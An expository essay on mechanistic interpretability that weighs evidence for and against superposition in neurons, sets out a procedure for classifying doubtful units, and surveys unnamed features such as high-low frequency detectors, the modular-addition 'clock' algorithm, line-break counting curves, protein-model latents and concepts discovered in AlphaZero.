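*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata published by Goodfire in October 2026, makes the most sweeping challenge to superposition, an idea Cammarata had helped to build the case for. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature, and knows of no other published circuit that could be an example.

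The essay attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture. Almost none of them were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The usual account, that unrelated things share a neuron because there are too few neurons, predicts that the small versions would have the most mixtures. The results are good evidence against that account for one kind of image classifier, though "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement.

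For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, or poles. About 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% do two related things, and nobody has worked out the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

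A month later, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published the companion study. They sort a neuron's activations by the neuron's role in the network's computation. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used it, then group those with similar traces into "modes". They report that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

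These estimates depend on whether researchers look at all activations or only strong ones, whether they look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs, and what they count as one concept.

### Strong activations or all of them

Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations, arguing that the model hardly uses the weak ones. The model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

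This is hard to reconcile with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the top tenth of images accounts for only about a third of a channel's effect in ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 is an image network, and their total counted helpful and harmful changes alike. Tigges and colleagues measured how the loss changes when many weak activations are removed together, and much of those activations' effect may cancel out.

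A small average rise in loss can also hide large rises on a few tokens. Suppose the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averages 2. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, which lowers that probability by about 6% if it affects every token equally. If one token in 100 accounts for the whole rise, its loss goes up by 5.8 and its probability drops by a factor of about 330. An unusual ability could therefore depend on weak activations without showing up in the average. testingthewaters wants to see the methods tried on texts with rare "glitch" tokens, which set off odd behaviour, and on the special instructions that developers stress in training.

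Even if weak activations never mattered, the strong ones could still come from a mixture of concepts. A neuron that is strongly active on one token in 100 could be responding to ten unrelated things that each occur once in 1,000 tokens. The superposition hypothesis assumes that features are rare. A labeller can use the 92.2% result to decide which activations to look at first, but needs evidence from the modes to show that those activations belong together.

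*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity holds in other models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stop the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the models grew faster than the share shrank.

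| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also objects that Goodfire left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

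Even if every neuron were labelled well, each prediction might still involve far too many labels for anyone to read. But none of this shows that neurons are mixtures, since 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

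Another result in the reply is more relevant to mixtures. Neurons in experts look very selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few different tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. When inneratom-ai instead grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from grouping the tokens. It isn't known whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate itself.

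Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the same neurons on their strongest activations and on samples from their whole range. A judge model had to tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. With only the strongest activations, the judge did about as well on neurons as on transcoder latents, but with samples from the whole range it did noticeably worse on neurons. A labeller can therefore find one concept at the top of a neuron's range and several further down, and both descriptions can be right.

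### Inputs or outputs

Most labels describe what activates a neuron, but one can also ask what the neuron does when it is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The activation varies with the input and determines the size and sign of the addition.

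In the first part of that work, the two researchers read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens each vector makes more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Their example is the "John" neuron, which is used for both a Gospel author and a password-cracking tool. This neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has a single function.

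That makes the output worth checking when the inputs seem unrelated, but it can also make a neuron seem more unified than it is. The apostle and the program have only a name in common. A neuron that added "bank" after passages about rivers and passages about loans would pass the same test, although most people would say that it serves two concepts. The words "at once" also matter, because if a neuron's vector helped with one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, neither text alone would count as a mixture.

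Other researchers at Anthropic still describe neurons in the older way. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. That is compatible with a rate of 1% per case, so the two groups may disagree more about terminology than about the facts.

Looking at what neurons do can also reveal a common purpose behind very different inputs. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of 42 neurons matters when the model completes "2*8=", when it finds the missing factor in 799 = 17 × 47, and when it converts kilometres to miles. All three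 tasks involve multiplication, but someone who sorted the prompts by subject might see only arithmetic exercises and travel writing, because a passage that gives a distance in two units doesn't mention multiplication.

### What counts as one concept

Cammarata explains most remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it already detects to something closely related, and then extends that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last triggers have nothing obvious in common, so a person who saw only those two would call the neuron a mixture.

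Weak activations make it even harder to tell a mixture from a single concept. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an audit might count as part of the same concept or as separate ones. The tool used to inspect a neuron may also make it look more mixed than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but an early tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Goodfire's study includes a neuron for Colorado that, in rare cases, also responds to tornadoes. Tornadoes occur in Colorado, and "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters, so one could reasonably call this one concept, two related concepts or an accident of spelling.

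Cammarata doesn't think the exact percentage matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron. Whatever the reason, "iy" alone is a bad label, because it doesn't predict a response to "do it yourself". But the reason affects how a labeller can find the neuron's other triggers. If neurons gain triggers in small steps, the labeller can search near the known ones, but if they pack unrelated things together, only a broad sample of inputs will turn up the rest.

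The two explanations also make different predictions about pairs of triggers. A researcher could show judges two triggers of the same neuron and two triggers of different neurons, and ask which pair belongs together. If packing is arbitrary, the judges should be right about half the time. The comparison matters because people are good at finding a link between any two things once they expect one, as with cats' eyes and headlights.

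### When the concept is spread over several units

A unit can also look like a mixture because it represents only part of a single concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning* (2026) deals with concepts that take several sparse-autoencoder latents to express. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski describe earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which latents for position in a line of text peaked at different character positions and together let the model predict where the line would break. The words that activate any one of these latents share no meaning, so a labeller who sorts them by subject will find a separate group for each subject. Plotting several of the latents against position shows the pattern.

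Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They measured how far removing neurons moved the prediction from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means no change. Removing all six gave a median of 4.99. Keeping these six and four neurons that are nearly always active, while removing the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. But removing any one of the six did almost nothing, so a labeller who tested only one would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

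It isn't clear how much of a model such groups can explain. Shilov and colleagues accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contribution of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may depend on many neurons at once, or the search may have missed the groups.

The dispute over neurons may also have a different answer for other units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. All layers share the residual stream, so the need to save space is much greater there. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If Linsefors is right, a labeller can often start with whole neurons but will still have to separate the contents of the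 residual stream.

### Classifying a doubtful unit

Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is a good example to practise on. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider it polysemantic. Its strong positive activations fall on words such as "red", "transparent", "clear", "display", "visible", "appearing" and "redirect".

1. **Sample the whole range.** The labeller separates positive from negative activations and draws inputs from each level of strength. If the inputs seem unrelated only at the weak end, the label can name the strong trigger and state the range it covers.
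2. **Group the inputs by what else is active.** Sorting by subject can separate inputs with the same trigger, so it is better to sort them by the other neurons that are active at the same time. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 50 neurons with k-means, a simple clustering method. Given examples from two groups, a judge model assigned a new text to the right one 93% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For neuron 5039, latents from a transcoder picked out "red", visibility, and transparency in the sense of openness and fairness.
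3. **Run the same grouping on a unit with one known concept.** K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, and a judge could easily tell a group of tabbies from a group of Siamese cats. The groups mean something only if they are more distinct than those of the known unit and reappear from another random start.
4. **Guess a common property and test it on new inputs.** Neuron 5039 might respond to how things look, in which case "opaque" and "shiny" should activate it. "Redirect" hints that spelling matters too. "Redo" has the letters without the colour, and "scarlet" has the colour without the letters.
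5. **Change the activation in one group at a time.** The labeller removes the unit's activation on the inputs of each group and records which predictions change. If nothing happens, the next step is to remove the units that are usually active with it as well, since they may be doing the same job.

The last two steps give four possible results:

| Does a common property predict new activations? | Does removal have the same kind of effect in every group? | Classification |
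|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One concept, which the labeller can now name |
| Yes | No | One concept that the network uses for several purposes |
| No | Yes | Several triggers with one output, like the "John" neuron |
| No | No | Probably a mixture |

Every "no" in the first column is provisional, because someone may later think of a better property. The second column may also show a "yes" only because the groups lead to the same word.

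If a unit probably responds to a mixture of concepts, the labeller can look for a combination of units that responds to one of them. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in this layer are active: neuron 5039, one for colours in general, and one for similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them stands for red alone. Two transcoder latents activate only on "red" in their strongest examples, and a weighted sum of four neurons comes close to the direction of each, with neuron 5039 and the colour neuron contributing most. The labeller then labels the combination "red" and gives neuron 5039 a list of its triggers.

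Sometimes the inputs that activate a unit form no stable groups and no guessed property fits them, yet removing the unit changes the same kind of prediction each time. Such a unit may stand for a single concept that has no name, so splitting it further is unlikely to help.

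## Describing features that had no word

Some units that fit no listed concept each represented a single property that nobody had thought to name. Researchers could describe a few of these properties in a sentence. Others required a formula, and one group still has no description that a person could use to recognise it.

### Where fine detail meets blur

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that activate where a finely detailed area meets a smooth or blurred one. They are called high-low frequency detectors because the technical term for fineness of detail is spatial frequency. Many of the photographs that activate them show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But "object boundary" would be the wrong label, because the neurons can also activate where no object ends,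 such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, or at the lettering of a watermark.

The researchers checked their description with harder tests than looking at the top images. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible. The resulting pictures always had fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, even when the procedure rewarded variety. They also made artificial patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and the difference in fineness. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

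The weights also fit the description. All the detectors take input from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine group on the left and negative ones on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse group. In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to the detectors help detect boundaries.

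A concept list could hold this property, but only after someone had described it. Broden's labels omit distinctions such as "left" and "top". The formulas of Mu and Andreas combine concepts at the same pixel, so they can't express that one thing lies beside another. Someone would have to add "fine detail to the left of blur" to the list and mark it in every image. Photographers already had a word for part of the property, "bokeh", which means the look of an out-of-focus background.

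Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, about 30% of the way through each network. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in mice. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. Overnight, they used the network to design 20 pictures per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all activate it strongly. The next day, they showed the mice these pictures and recorded from the same neurons. On average, the pictures produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best picture, while the network had predicted at least 85%.

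Many of the neurons responded most strongly when one half of their part of the image contained a fixed pattern and the other half contained any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes and ran these pictures through the predictive network. For 99% of the neurons, the picture that produced the strongest response contained a boundary, and for 39% the two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes.

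Ding and colleagues themselves point out the parallel with high-low frequency detectors, though they had set out to study how neurons tolerate changes in an image. The match is loose. For 22% of the neurons, the best boundary was one where only the direction of the stripes changed, a case that the description of the artificial neurons doesn't cover. Still, if the parallel holds, animals may have used something like this property long before anyone described it.

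### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out almost completely how a small network does arithmetic. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised them, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

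The researchers noticed that the network's activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network used five, those with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it treats a number n as an angle on a circle:

θₖ(n) = 360° × k × n / 113

The calculation then has three steps, which can be followed for 100 + 50 with k = 14.

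1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. After removing full turns, 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 50 has an angle of 70.1°.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum of the angles, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here this gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) = −0.86, the cosine of 210.3°.
3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between this angle and c's own angle. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 gets the highest possible score, cos 0° = 1.

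One frequency is not enough to distinguish 37 from every other number. With k = 14, the angle for 45 is only 3.2° from the angle for 37, so 45 scores 0.998. The other four frequencies separate the two. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made the answers much worse, while keeping only these five lowered the error by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas built from sines and cosines of one frequency each. The error rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

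Someone labelling this network from its top inputs would have had little chance of finding the right label. A direction that follows the cosine for k = 42 is highest for the numbers 0, 35, 78, 43, 70, 8 and 105, in that order. None of the labels "even", "prime" and "greater than 50" fits these numbers. Sorting them by size gives a hint, because the gaps alternate between 8 and 27.

In a sense, the researchers did use a concept list, made up of waves. The Fourier transform can write any function of these 113 inputs as a sum of waves, so it would have returned an answer even for a network that worked quite differently. The evidence that this network used waves comes from how few it needed and what happened when the researchers removed them. Every part of the description was familiar from school trigonometry, but its use for addition was new. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular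 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later researchers named this the "Clock" algorithm.

### Counting characters along a curve

Language models use a similar geometry to decide when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens and can't see the end of a line coming, so it has to count the characters in them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The ten latents for position in a line that Shabalin and Piotrowski describe come from this study. One covers roughly characters 35 to 55, and another 45 to 65.

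The overlapping ranges suggested that the latents were pieces of something continuous. To see it, the researchers averaged the residual stream separately for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Position along the curve gives the count.

A straight line could also represent a count, but it would need a very large range to keep 150 positions far enough apart. A curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a second curve. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, rotate the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match closest just before the line is full. Several heads do this with different offsets because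 a single head can't distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its six dimensions from the activations. This made predictions much worse only where a new line was due. In another test, where the text had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", the researchers swapped in the average activation for a different count, which changed whether the model started a new line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds evidence from a small transformer trained only on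 line breaks. Removing the dimensions that later hold the count had no effect early in training, but it had a growing effect as the curve formed.

A concept list could easily include "35 to 55 characters into the line", but someone would have to think of it first. Gurnee and colleagues began by training classifiers to detect quantities they guessed the model would track, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and had almost no success. They made progress only after they learned from the latents which quantities to look for.

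A good score could also have hidden the form of the representation. A straight-line fit to the activations predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Someone who stopped there would have correctly concluded that the model represents the count, but would have missed the curve that lets it use the count.

### Protein features with no entry in the database

Protein language models are a natural place to look for unnamed features. They learn to predict hidden parts of proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as other language models predict words. People have no everyday intuition for these sequences, but biologists have annotated many of them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of a small model, ESM-2-8M. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot collection of annotations,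 such as binding sites and structural motifs.

Simon and Zou counted a match if F1 was above 0.5, but they had to change the definition of recall. Many annotations cover a domain, a section of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a latent may activate on only a few of them. One latent activates on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision was 1, but its ordinary recall was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the latent activated anywhere in it, which raised this latent's recall and F1 to 1. The rule is sensible for finding which concept a latent relates to, but it hides that the label is far broader than the latent.

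Even so, Swiss-Prot annotations provided labels for fewer than 20% of the latents. Some of the others respond to things that biologists know well, such as a structure called the hexapeptide beta helix, which has no Swiss-Prot annotation. In other cases, the concept was on the list but an individual protein lacked the annotation. For example, one latent responds to a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had this annotation, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein also has the motif. The usual measure counts the latent's response to that protein as an error, although Swiss-Prot was missing the annotation.

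In a follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (2025), Silberg, Simon and Zou compared latents with more than 20 sources of annotations and found at least 491 labels missing from one of them. They also found latents that respond to patterns finer than any database entry. These latents are better candidates for unnamed features, though a phrase like "the first part of domain X" may be enough to name them.

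Even with a longer list of concepts, most latents seem to go unlabelled. *RumiFold* (2026) compares the latents of an autoencoder for a different protein model, ESM-C, with more than 9,000 concepts and labels 21.3% of them. This is similar to the earlier figure, but the two come from different models and matching rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Missing annotations again count as errors, so 21.3% is a lower bound.

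Language models can describe latents that the databases can't label. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activate a latent to different degrees, had it describe the latent, and then had it use the description to predict activations on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72 over 1,200 latents, and it hardly depended on how well Swiss-Prot concepts matched the latent. However, Claude also received Swiss-Prot's information about the new proteins, so some of the descriptions may just name a protein family. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for each of 16,384 latents of a larger model in the ESM-C family. This isn't evidence that each latent has a biological meaning, since a language model can write something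 about any set of proteins.

Researchers who study models of single cells have investigated whether unlabelled latents are just noise. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), 41–55% of latents had no annotation, but at least 95% of these tended to be active together with annotated ones. This is weak evidence that they carry known biology, because nearly all the latents fell into just 6 to 12 groups, and almost any latent would have shared a group with annotated ones.

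Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* offers a similar lesson from whole proteins. It examined about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. A protein language model placed about 90 of them far from everything familiar, as expected for new protein families. A search of the full databases then found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600. The predicted structures of the 32 proteins with no known relative showed no new fold. Only 7 proteins were both unusual by the model's measure and without a known relative.

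Most of the matches don't reveal what the proteins do, because 82% of them lead to another entry marked "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". But Lindsey's results show that neither a missing label nor an unusual activation is a sign of something new. The 80% of protein latents without a Swiss-Prot label therefore reflect the limits of the database more than the limits of human concepts. Nobody has sorted the remaining latents into known, new and meaningless.

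### Patterns too faint to see

People can check the properties described so far for themselves, at least with a computer's help. This is harder with adversarial examples, such as a dog photograph with changes too small for people to see that make a classifier answer "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes add patterns that are real evidence for "cat". They call these patterns non-robust features because they help to classify ordinary images but tiny changes can reverse them.

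In their best-known experiment, the researchers made a training set in which every label looks wrong.

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly, until an ordinary classifier answered "cat".
3. They labelled the changed photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on many such pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

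Because the class was random, what people see in the pictures did not predict the labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. In a stricter version, the wrong class was always the next one on the list, so every dog, for example, was labelled a frog. A classifier that relied on what people see would call real dogs frogs and get nothing right, but this one was right about 44% of the time.

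So the faint changes contain something that carries over to real photographs, but it is less clear what that is. The labels in the new training set are the first classifier's outputs, so the second classifier may partly be copying how the first classifies images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than any non-robust features.

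Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, build on a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues to offer another explanation. In superposition, each direction overlaps slightly with many others. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 100 other features. An attacker who raises each of those features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although no single feature has changed much. All 100 could be ordinary features, such as stripes and shadows. On this account, the attack may work through many small errors that add up, with no hidden cat pattern to understand.

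In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that reducing superposition made attacks harder, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. They confirmed only the second effect in a ResNet-18, so it is still unclear how much of real classifiers' vulnerability comes from superposition. Their account also has to explain why a second network can learn to recognise real cats from the relabelled photographs, which shouldn't happen if the overlaps were accidents of one network. A possible explanation is that networks trained on similar images arrange their features in similar ways, and so make similar errors.

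A concept list can contain a non-robust feature, because the program needs only a function that gives a value for each image, and a trained classifier can supply one. The search might then return an excellent match, but the label would mean nothing to a human reader.

### Do capable models converge on human concepts?

There are two general expectations about how common unnamed features will be. One is that networks trained to deal with the same world will develop much the same concepts, whatever their design. The other is that concepts depend on what a system perceives and what it is trained to do, so models will keep producing unfamiliar ones.

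The best-known version of the first is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the structure of the same reality. If representations in the brain approach it too, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better.

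Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption, and checking whether the models agree on each input's nearest neighbours or on the whole pattern of similarities. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these scores can rise just because the models are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of the inputs to measure the score expected by chance, much as a labeller can shuffle a unit's activations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend in overall similarity then largely disappeared, while larger models still agreed more on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two models may both put "fox" next to "dog", although one places them close together and the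 other far apart.

Agreement on neighbours is a real form of convergence, but it is weak evidence about labels. One model could put foxes next to dogs because they have similar shapes, and another because the words occur in similar sentences. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same thing. It argues that a stronger test would look at how the models use their representations in a task.

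*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concludes that they represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. It also reports that untrained models are more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, which would mean that training makes models less similar. But Gröger and colleagues found that scores of this kind are easy to inflate, so the size of the difference may not mean much.

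Modular addition gives some support to each side. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, also using waves and the trigonometric rule. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* recounts other researchers' finding that changing the training settings can lead to a different method for the same sums.

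The line-counting example fits the second expectation well, since a model that reads tokens has to count characters where a person can just look. With proteins, the difference is in the data, because nothing leads a model that learns only from amino-acid sequences to divide them up as biologists do. Non-robust features, if they are real, would come from a difference in goals, because training rewards a classifier for any pattern that gives the right answer, whether or not people could see it. AlphaZero's chess concepts may be another example.

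High-low frequency detectors show why the two expectations are compatible. Several networks converged on them independently, and mice may have something similar, but people had no word for the property these detectors respond to. Even if all capable models ended up with the same features, those features could still be missing from every concept list. Convergence would still help the labeller, because a description worked out for one model would be useful for the next.

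### No word yet, or beyond understanding

If researchers can describe a property and use the description to predict new activations, the property at most lacks a word. The high-low frequency detectors, the waves for modular addition and the character count all pass this test. The only obstacle to labelling the character count was that nobody had thought of it.

The modular-addition network also shows that people may be able to understand a feature by following a rule that describes it, even if they can't recognise the feature by eye. Nobody can look at the numbers 35, 78 and 43 and see that they belong together, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the rule and calculate which number comes next.

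It is much harder to show that people could *never* grasp a feature. Even if they failed after good examples and instruction, a better teacher might succeed. Of the cases here, only non-robust features come close to meeting this standard. Ilyas and colleagues call them "incomprehensible to humans", but they infer this from the features' brittleness. Brittleness suggests that people don't use these patterns in everyday vision, but someone might still be able to describe them with instruments, as happened with the waves. If Gorton and Lewis are right, many adversarial examples don't even contain a single feature to grasp.

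## Teaching a new concept to people and to models

People learn many concepts from examples, without a description. Chess coaches, for instance, give students puzzles that share a theme, and the students get better at spotting that theme in their own games. This might also work for a feature that nobody can put into words. Researchers have tried it with AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program that is stronger than any person.

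### Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

The earlier work on AlphaZero started from a list of concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used well over 100 concepts that chess players already had, such as king safety and whether a player still has both bishops. Many of them came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that judged positions with a hand-written formula. For each concept and each layer, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. These linear formulas predicted many concepts well, although AlphaZero's training included no human games.

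The list covered the later layers less well. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 main layers, then levelled off or fell. When the researchers split the activations into parts without using the list, they couldn't explain most of the parts in later layers. Late in training, Stockfish's scores for material and threats also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations, even as AlphaZero got stronger.

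In 12 of the positions where the formula for Stockfish's total score did worst, it was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network looks ahead to such captures, while Stockfish leaves them to a separate search. "Stockfish's score" was therefore a fairly good label, but the network was computing something slightly different.

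### Finding concepts without a list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the final version of the 2023 study, looked for concepts that only the machine has. AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves with a tree search that plays out possible continuations. From one position, the search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones. The researchers assume that AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, and that the concept is a direction v in a layer's activation space. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a worse one, they look for the v that minimises

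|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, with v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Minimising this sum pushes most entries of v to zero. As written, the conditions also allow v to be all zeros, so the left side must exceed the right by some margin, say 1. Suppose the two lines differ by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. The best v is then (0.5, 0, 0), because the first entry is enough to tell the lines apart both times. Worse lines that branch off later add conditions, making an accidental solution less likely. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

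Other positions where the same v meets these conditions serve as examples of the concept. The researchers call them prototypes.

### The filter for teachability

Many of these vectors stand for known ideas or fit only one position. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether another network could learn each concept.

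1. They chose a pupil, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes.
2. They trained the pupil to imitate the final version's choices on some of the prototypes.
3. They tested it on the remaining prototypes and compared it with a pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

For the concepts shown in the paper, the pupil trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, it played these positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of ordinary training. It also improved more on random positions, so some of what it learned was general chess skill.

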